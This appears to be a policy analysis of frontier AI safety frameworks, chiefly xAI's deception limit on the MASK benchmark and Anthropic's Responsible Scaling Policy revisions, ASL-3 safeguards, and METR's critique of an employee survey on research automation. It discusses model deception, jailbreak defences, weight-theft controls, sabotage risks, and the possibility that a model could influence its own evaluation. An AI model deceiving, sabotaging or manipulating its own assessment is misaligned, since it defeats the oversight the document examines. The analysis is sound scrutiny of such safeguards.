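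The pass mark had a similar problem. xAI did not explain why it chose 50% over, say, 20%, or connect the figure to any estimate of harm. When it published the limit, its main model already scored 43%, so that model could pass without improving. This does not prove that xAI picked the number to fit the model. A company setting its first limit will naturally look at how its models perform, and would be foolish to choose a limit it knew it could not meet. But a limit chosen that way reflects current performance and is little guide to what is safe.

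When a benchmark score decides release, a developer can train its model to score better. xAI added honesty instructions to Grok 4's system prompt, trained Grok 4.1 to be honest, and penalised deception when it trained Grok 4.20. Training a model to lie less is good, but the score may improve for reasons that have little to do with the original worry. xAI thought Grok 4.20 possibly scored better because it followed instructions more closely. It blamed the same change for making the model easier to misuse. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, against 16% for Grok 4. If xAI was right about the cause, one change improved the score that decided the model's release and weakened a safeguard that had no limit.

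### The case for a number

The LessWrong critic needed only two public documents to find the breach, one stating the limit and the other the score. If xAI had promised to release models only when the risk of deception was "acceptable", no outsider could have shown that it broke the promise. Anthropic's threshold came to be decided by judgement, which makes it much harder for outsiders to check.

A fixed number also restricts what a company can say afterwards. xAI explained away the 71.9%, but readers can see that the explanation came after the result and that the rule contains no such exception. Because MASK is public, other researchers can also run it.

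This defence is sound, but it requires a framework to specify how the test is run as well as the score. xAI's framework did not specify which system prompt to use, whether the model should reason first, or which version of the test counted. Changing the system prompt alone could move Grok 4 Fast's score from 47% to 21%. Private tests are harder to check. In November 2025 xAI disclosed that earlier model cards had reported results from a refusal test in six languages when it had used only the English questions. An outsider without access to the test had little chance of finding that mistake.

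xAI's framework also gave no consequence for failure. It stated more clearly than most what result would count as a no, but it did not require anyone to hold back a model that got one, and xAI alone decided what to do. The programming model failed by more than 20 percentage points, and customers got it all the same.

### Replacing the numbers with judgement

xAI (2026) issued a new version of the framework, effective 30 June 2026, and still cited it that August. MASK and both numerical limits are gone. xAI now promises to proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were.

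Parts of this are an improvement. xAI now counts attacks by human experts as evidence alongside benchmarks, allows for a margin of safety, and promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. It has also removed the clause about benefits outweighing a benchmark's risks.

However, xAI refers to thresholds and risk tiers in the new text without giving them. In the card for Grok 4.6, xAI states that the model scores below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. The model scored 67.4% on a virology test that xAI uses to assess this knowledge. In earlier cards, xAI put human experts at about 22% on the same test. If the threshold is a score on that test, it must be above 67.4%, but xAI has not published it. xAI now describes the MASK result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

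The timing suggests that xAI did not drop the limit to escape it. xAI kept the limit in August and September 2025, when it was a problem, and removed it only after Grok 4.20 had passed comfortably. Dropping it was reasonable because MASK was a poor test of control. But xAI published no better number in its place and gave no reasons for the change, so outsiders can no longer catch a breach.

### xAI among its peers

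In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that some other companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They assessed the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one, including xAI, before xAI's 2026 version came out.

They drew 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. They scored each company on each criterion, giving 780 scores in all, and for each score they quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning. On having a senior executive in charge of risk, for example, Anthropic got 75%, three companies that mentioned a related role got 25%, and the median was zero. They then weighted the criteria and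 combined each company's scores into an overall percentage.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best score achieved on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore make up much of the shortfall by copying what competitors already do, especially in governance, where the median was 20% and matching the best scores would give 75%. In risk analysis, matching them would give only 39%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

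Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Under the study's standard, a company states the probability and severity of harm it would accept. It then chooses measurable indicators and uses a model of the risk to justify why staying within them keeps the harm below that level. Most frameworks fall short because they use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. xAI's 2025 framework had an unusually exact indicator for loss of control. But it did not state an acceptable level of harm or argue how the indicator related to one, so readers could learn very little about the risk xAI was accepting.

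Stelling and colleagues caution that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do. They assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company may take precautions that it never writes down. It may also publish a clear limit and release a model well above that limit six days later, and a score based on the text of its framework would not change.

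## Anthropic in 2025 and early 2026: deciding whether a threshold was crossed

xAI could settle its condition by running a test. Anthropic defines its thresholds as abilities, so someone has to judge whether a model has reached one. Under version 2 of its policy, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that judgement, and the burden of proof lay with the company. To release a model under its existing safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the next threshold, even after foreseeable improvements in how people prompt and equip it. Anthropic calls such a finding a rule-out. If it could not make the case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

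Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on tests chosen in advance. The company dropped them in 2024 because they might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. To rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic now needed an account of the main ways the model could cause harm, strong test results, evidence that a well-equipped attacker could not get much more out of the model, and an informal forecast of the next round of results. It found this hard to do for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and again for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

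### Biological weapons and Claude Opus 4

The threshold in question for Opus 4 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured this help against what the same people could do with the online resources available in 2023, and conceded that the comparison is hard in practice.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from a small controlled trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. According to *Claude 4*, an online primer on the models, the control group scored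 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had set its limit at 2.8 times and judged the result too close to rule the danger out.

A trial of this size could not have shown whether the model was above or below 2.8. The primer gives a margin of 13 percentage points for each score. If the control group's true score was 38% and the other group's was 50%, the ratio would be 1.3. If the true scores were 12% and 76%, also within the margins, it would be above 6. The ratio also has a ceiling, discussed in an exchange in *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a LessWrong post. When the control group scores 25%, even a perfect plan scores only four times as high. The trial also covered only written plans and included no laboratory work.

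The other evidence was mixed. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reports that Anthropic's red-teamers found a substantially higher risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. But Opus 4 also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. It did about as well as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on automated tests of computational biology. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

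### Acting without a finding

Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the first time, without claiming that the model had crossed the threshold. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg quote the company's reason, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", and ask how exactly it reached that view. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, similarly said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain the model could help a novice terrorist build a far more destructive weapon, but could not rule it out.

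The trial was only part of the reason. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next top model stronger protections whether or not the model turned out to need them. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they were required and expected to need practice running them. It added that testing takes longer as models approach a threshold, so waiting for a firm answer would have delayed either the release or the safeguards.

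Anthropic would therefore probably have applied the new protections to Opus 4 at launch even if the model had scored better. But the tests did affect how Anthropic treated its models. It tested the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time, found more modest improvements, and concluded that it did not approach the level of concern. According to the primer, Sonnet 4 raised scores in the trial by a factor of 1.7.

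### What the stricter standard required

The ASL-3 Standard covers misuse of the released model and theft of its weights. Anthropic added Constitutional Classifiers to guard against misuse. These language models scan prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and clearly permitted uses and generated artificial examples of each.

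The safeguards mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's defences. Anthropic's advisers thought a weapons project would need help with many steps over a long time, so the company did not try to block every individual fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It backed up its filters with slower monitoring, rewards for outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and a process for fixing weaknesses within days or weeks. At launch the filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

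Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect model weights against theft. An employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. The company also began to limit how fast data can leave its systems. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, the limit would make them slow to copy out and give staff a better chance of noticing a theft.

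These measures were substantive. The filters used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, and outside attackers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it fixed. But the standard was vague about what would count as failure. Red-teaming had to show that attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help, and the policy deliberately set no pass mark and no minimum number of red-teaming hours. The tables in Anthropic's report list a measure for every criterion, and the report refers readers elsewhere for a fuller argument that the safeguards against misuse are sufficient.

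Such a table can prove little. For example, Anthropic expected in its policy that 5–10% of employees would need to work on security. It reported 5.2%, including "security-adjacent" roles, and counted the criterion as fulfilled. The figure is within the range but is very weak evidence about whether a criminal group could steal the weights.

### The edit eight days before launch

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed the security standard that it was about to apply. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The main text still listed employees among the people Anthropic had to guard against, and the exception was in a footnote. In its log of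 policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a "minor revision".

The company gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it worried mainly that large numbers of people might get a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. It thought employees added little to the risk because few of them would be able to steal the weights. For research automation, it worried about an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require theft.

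Critics thought Anthropic had weakened its security standard at the last minute in order to meet it. They pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees could request access, and that the exception would be large if most technical staff could. Criminals also often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that does not try to defend against its own insiders may be poorly protected against organised cybercrime, which the standard still covered.

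The critics also suspected that Anthropic had been in breach until 14 May. It had to secure a model once it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, presumably some time before the release, and its security at that point may have met only the later, narrower standard. The critics allowed for innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep up.

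Anthropic's argument is fairly convincing for biological weapons, where a jailbreak that anyone can copy from a website would reach far more people than one stolen copy of the model, at least at first. It is weaker for the research automation threshold, where the same security standard applied. A model that can do a researcher's work is worth stealing for commercial or military reasons, and a reckless rival could use it to speed up its own development.

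Anthropic published the new text, a comparison with the old one and its reasons for the change. The policy also required the board's approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. None of this shows whether the company met the old standard on 13 May. Anthropic could have answered the suspicion by stating that it had, ideally with an auditor's confirmation. Without such a statement, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic changed the rule because it was overambitious or to avoid having to meet it.

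### Claude Opus 4.6 and the saturated tests

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, ASL-3 protections were already routine for its top models. The harder decision was whether the model had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, which means it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company feared that such models could accelerate AI progress until its methods of assessing risk no longer worked. Later that month, it rewrote its safety policy and redefined the research threshold by the pace of AI progress.

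Anthropic had built a set of difficult programming and research tasks to rule this ability out. Once models pass such a test, it is saturated and can no longer be used to rule the ability out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Opus 4.6, reports that the model had saturated most of the automated tests. One test involved making a piece of code run faster. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of an expert's work, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup using an experimental scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. With the standard scaffold, it achieved less than half that speedup, so a better scaffold might bring out more ability on other tasks too.

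Anthropic was right that passing these tests does not show that the model could do a researcher's job. A researcher has to manage vague projects for weeks, notice when a plan has stopped making sense and know what colleagues need. A model that excels at well-defined tasks may do none of this well. But under Anthropic's own policy, a lack of good evidence either way was supposed to count against ruling out that a model had crossed a threshold. The policy allowed release under ASL-3 if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next thresholds. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but in the same document described a "gray zone" in which the distance to the threshold was unclear. It is hard to see how the model could meet the policy's condition if that distance was unclear.

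The biology tests were also becoming less useful. The next biology threshold was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the lower mark on all six computational biology tasks. The company instead put weight on a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols contained an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18.

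Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, so a model now had to be considerably better to trigger the warning. The change didn't affect this result, since the Opus 4.6 group's average of 6.6 is above both thresholds. It may affect later results, because the group using the previous model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6, which is much closer to the old threshold than to the new one. That group had four days for the task and the Opus 4.6 group had three, so it is hard to say whether the newer model was less helpful.

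Anthropic's engineers, working under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could use such access to influence its own assessment, but it found no sign of such intentions in Opus 4.6.

### Sixteen members of staff

Because the automated tests were no longer informative, Anthropic based its decision about research automation mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees. It asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that Opus 4.6, with improvements in scaffolding and tools, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, but this one deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles.

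Eleven of the 16 answered that this was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of these last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes, such as that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It summarised the survey as 0 of 16.

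METR later found that this was not quite accurate. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the same evidence as it appears in Anthropic's first Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers from all the company's models. One of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it more accurate to say that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

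Even if none of the 16 people said yes, up to about 17% of all technical employees could still believe that the model meets the threshold, at 95% confidence. This assumes that Anthropic picked the 16 at random. If 17% of the staff would say yes, the chance that none of the 16 would is 0.83^16, or about 5%. If the person who never directly answered counts as a yes, the limit rises to about 26%. The first round of answers, five yeses out of 16, would be compatible with anything from about 11% to 59%.

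The respondents were not a random sample, so these figures overstate how much the survey can show. Anthropic also had not set a number of yes answers in advance that would keep it from ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold. It said only that it would broadly expect many yes answers, across most or all fields of work, if a model had crossed it.

METR saw the questionnaire and found that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic could therefore have reported the same unanimous result whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at zero. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely" (below 1%) or letting people write in any percentage.

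METR also noticed that the survey's title and opening lines stated that employees' answers would help decide whether the model needed the next level of protection. The heading above the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Both might have made employees more likely to answer no.

The follow-up was similarly one-sided. Asking people about contradictory answers was reasonable, but Anthropic contacted only those whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of the eleven who said no may also have misunderstood the threshold, perhaps by imagining a harder one, but nobody checked. METR, which had read only summaries of the conversations, saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five.

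### What staff opinion can show

A larger and better-worded survey would measure opinion more precisely, but opinion would still be a poor guide to what the model can do. Respondents had to make a forecast about tools that nobody had built yet. METR, which has run controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, doubts that people judge such effects well, especially when they have spent little time with a model and have to guess what it could do with better tools.

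Anthropic acknowledged a trade-off in its choice of respondents. The heaviest users know the model best, but their work tends to be unusually easy to automate. Other employees are more representative but have less experience with the model. Respondents' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 had raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between jobs, but it also suggests that they were not all measuring the same thing. All 16 also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and a finding that the model had crossed the threshold would have brought extra obligations.

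The employees' comments were more useful than their votes because they described specific weaknesses that a researcher could check. Employees said the model lacked taste in finding simple solutions, struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of context in large codebases. These weaknesses concern the long, messy work that the automated tests left out. A more direct test would give the model a few months of real entry-level assignments, mix its results with those of new employees, and have managers grade them without knowing which were which. That would be slow, and the model might be out of date before the results were in.

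The reliance on a survey alarmed Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3 but thought its system for deciding this had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse. METR similarly agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the Risk Report's evidence inadequate to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field.

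That second kind of evidence exists only after a release, so it could not have supported the decision in February. METR also objected that full automation is the wrong thing to rule out. Progress could become dangerously fast without any entry-level researcher being fully replaced, for example if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

### Acting as if a threshold had been crossed

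Precautionary activation, as with Opus 4, is useful when it will take months to establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. The filters worked from the first day while Anthropic went on testing, and nobody had to settle a dispute about a small trial before switching them on. Activating protections unnecessarily uses some computing power and inconveniences some biologists, but the decision can be reversed. *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's announcement of the measures, reserves the right to remove them if the model turns out to be below the threshold.

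But the company still does not know how capable its model is, and how strong the safeguards need to be depends on that. Filters that are good enough for a model slightly above the threshold may not be enough for one far above it. Anthropic also had to rule out that the model had crossed the next threshold, using the same kinds of evidence that had just proved inconclusive. In 2025 that conclusion was plausible, because there is a wide gap between helping a novice and helping a state weapons programme. By 2026 Anthropic was much less comfortable drawing it.

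With Opus 4.6, by contrast, Anthropic said it could rule out that the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but voluntarily did most of what a crossing would have required. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a report identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every frontier model more capable than that one, so that compliance would not depend on subjective judgements of ability. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February, a few days after releasing the model.

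This made the survey much less important than it appears. If all 16 employees had said yes, Anthropic would have needed the same security and much the same report. A formal crossing would still have meant that the policy required Anthropic to make an acceptable argument about sabotage, and Anthropic would have had to examine more closely the next research threshold, which required protection against theft by states. Apart from these requirements, whether the commitment was met in substance depended on whether the sabotage report could have concluded that the risk was too high, and whether anyone would then have held the model back.

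A company can take this kind of precaution only if there is a next set of safeguards to adopt. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define each safety level before training a model at the level below, arguing that thresholds do not come in neat groups. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether treating Opus 4 only "as if" it had reached ASL-3 meant that the company had not technically broken the original promise.

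In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said only that it expected to require ASL-4 protections for models that could help a state weapons programme, and that it planned to describe those protections later. In February 2026 the company admitted to "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about whether it could rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold. Its policy contained no ASL-4 standard to apply as a precaution, and it released the model under ASL-3.

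## Anthropic's 2026 policy: removing the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, replacing the version in which it had planned to describe its ASL-4 standard. The new version contains no ASL-4. Anthropic also removed its promise to stop training or releasing models whenever it can't keep their risks acceptably low.

### What Anthropic had promised

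Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, the company said it would first look for temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If it found none, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also monitor new models during training, and pause training if one became as capable as the model it could not yet secure.

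Anthropic thought it would rarely need the harsher steps, because temporary measures would usually be available. Still, few developers have specified as precisely what they would do if their safeguards were inadequate.

A footnote weakened the promise by allowing that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

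The 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version, and Williams and Freund conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that all the company's commitments were conditional in principle from then on. They were writing on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but gave their own views. Anthropic still could not use the exception, which was in a footnote, merely because the safeguards were too hard to build. Another company also had to be crossing the threshold recklessly, or be about to.

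### Plans for the company and advice for the industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The company will promote the industry recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy lists both its own plans and the industry recommendations for each of four levels of AI capability.

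| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make new and far worse weapons | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | A strong argument that also covers well-resourced attackers |
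| Sabotage organisations that rely on it heavily | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Pursue a list of security, monitoring and testing projects, and report on them | A strong argument that covers states, malicious employees and the AI's own goals |

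The gap between the columns is widest for the most capable models. Anthropic had expected to require ASL-4 security, meant to stop states from stealing model weights, for any model that could help a state weapons programme or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Roughly equivalent protection now appears only among the industry recommendations. Anthropic had also promised that once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, it would make a written case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. As Williams and Freund point out, it no longer commits to writing one, although its new reports may include some of the same material. They also stress that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

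In its recommendations, Anthropic asks for "strong arguments" because it had come to think that a fixed list of controls was too rigid for models that did not exist yet. It now uses safety levels only to describe protections already in place. Strong arguments are much like safety cases, and someone has to judge whether they are strong enough. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument looks like. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether those arguments are adequate, but each company will assess its own until a third party is given that power.

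Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy. One goal is to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic reports whether it meets them and says it will try not to lower them just because it is failing to meet them.

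By 2 April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals. It had launched several ambitious security research projects and written an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals only required Anthropic to start or write something, so meeting them is little evidence of whether the models became safer. Anthropic then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the projects, which should be more informative.

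### When Anthropic would still hold a model back

Anthropic retained some promises to delay but made them depend on its competitors. An appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, limits these promises to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating research.

If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Pausing uses up that lead, so a company six months ahead would probably not have to pause under this clause for much longer than six months.

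Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. It must then match or exceed their overall protections before going on. The promise for individual safeguards is looser. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

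If Anthropic is slightly ahead and one careless rival is close behind, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe. The promises also don't apply if Anthropic can't tell how far along its rivals are or how well they protect their models, and it acknowledges that it will often lack this information. The 2025 policy, by contrast, treated uncertainty about a model's abilities as a reason for caution.

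Version 3.1 also made explicit that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic was already free to pause, and it presents the added sentence as a clarification. Readers can't use the sentence to predict when Anthropic would pause.

### The moving threshold for automated research

The promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, so when they take effect depends heavily on how Anthropic defines the research threshold. It has used three definitions since February 2026.

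In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. This was far more demanding than the old AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, which Anthropic had so much trouble applying to Opus 4.6. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had previously interpreted the next threshold, AI R&D-5, in this way.

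In version 3.1 Anthropic clarified that the new definition refers to AI systems themselves improving twice as fast, not to researchers becoming twice as productive. The earlier wording allowed either reading. Suppose developers normally increase their computing power and the efficiency of their methods threefold each in a year, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. Doubling that rate of progress would fit two years' gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because experiments also need computing power.

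Version 3.1 set two ways to cross the threshold. The first was for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second was for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. For the second, automation also had to be a plausible cause of the faster progress, and the trend had to be one that could lead to still faster progress.

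Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, narrows the second route. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic has observed without significant AI help, over at least three generations of models. Suppose that progress without AI help has been a ninefold gain a year. Computing power then becomes scarce, and progress would slow to threefold, but AI help keeps it at ninefold. A ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains (3 × 3 = 9), so progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI help, which meets version 3.1's speed test. It doesn't meet version 3.4's added requirement, because progress is no faster than before.

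Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace may continue. That is a reasonable argument about acceleration, but a company whose AI systems already do half the work of progress has other problems, such as how well people can check that work and whether the AI could sabotage it. Anthropic covers sabotage under a separate threshold, but crossing it triggers neither the promises to delay nor a compulsory external review.

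In version 3.3, dated 26 May, Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. To meet it, an AI must now be able to stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. This is more demanding than the earlier wording, "significantly help". But the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, whereas before it had to be far worse. It is hard to say whether the threshold is now higher or lower overall.

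### Risk Reports

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which accompanies a particular model, each report covers all the company's public models and any internal ones it judges significantly more dangerous than those it has already reported on. For each type of threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk and report any goals it missed.

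Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it seems to add little to the risk from other companies' models. A report could therefore conclude that a model is dangerous and that Anthropic will keep offering it. The 2025 policy would have required better safeguards, unless Anthropic used the competitor clause. Under the 2026 policy, no particular level of risk requires Anthropic to stop offering a model, although the promises to delay may apply if the model is highly capable.

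The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, make the resulting decisions about development and release, and then send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other developers create anyway, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. In that case, Anthropic must also describe how its models compare with competitors', what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to promote regulation.

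This is a real constraint, because each body can refuse. It also gives the Trust more power than it had under the 2025 policy, when the board only had to consult it before changing the policy. However, the 2026 policy leaves open who decides whether marginal risk played "a major role", and the two executives who write the first decision will have some influence over that.

Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed externally if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version is "significantly redacted". Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. Redactions are significant if they hide so much important information that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that a report's redactions are significant. Since version 3.2 of 29 April,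 the Trust can also request a public or private review of all or part of any Risk Report.

Anthropic chooses the reviewer, but since version 3.2 it has needed the Trust's approval. In version 3.1 it only had to consult the board and the Trust. Reviewers must have experience in testing for dangerous abilities and reasons to be candid. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have a close personal relationship with anyone there.

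Among Anthropic's plans for models that automate research, the policy's table lists Risk Reports "subject to external review" without mentioning any condition about redactions. This suggests a broader commitment, but according to a footnote the table only summarises other parts of the policy, so the narrower rule presumably applies.

That rule makes some sense, because anyone can review a report that hides nothing important. But outside experts may still need to question staff or inspect models, which a complete report doesn't let them do. The timing also limits what a compulsory review can do. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the two executives have normally approved it. A reviewer can publish harsh criticism, including of Anthropic's conduct, but cannot delay a release. Anthropic says it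 will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

### The first Risk Report

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. In the section on automated research, which METR criticised, Anthropic used the survey of 16 employees from the Opus 4.6 assessment and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low.

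Many more yes answers would have suggested the opposite, but the survey was less decisive under the new threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Even ten yes answers would have shown at most that some staff thought the model could do a junior colleague's job, which is much less than doubling the pace of progress. To test for that, Anthropic would have to measure the pace of its own research.

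Customers had already been using Opus 4.6 for some weeks when the report came out, so the report could not have affected the model's release. A bad finding could still have led Anthropic to restrict or withdraw the model. But when Anthropic announced the new policy and linked to the report, it named no model it had restricted or delayed as a result. It also noted that none of its models yet required external review. On the evidence available, the research section explained a decision Anthropic had already made.

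The report is still somewhat useful because Anthropic wrote down its reasoning, which let METR find the flaws in the survey. If Anthropic repeats the exercise every few months, outsiders can check whether it repeats the mistakes. But nobody can learn from this first report what finding would make the company stop.

### Would a pause by one company make the world safer?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

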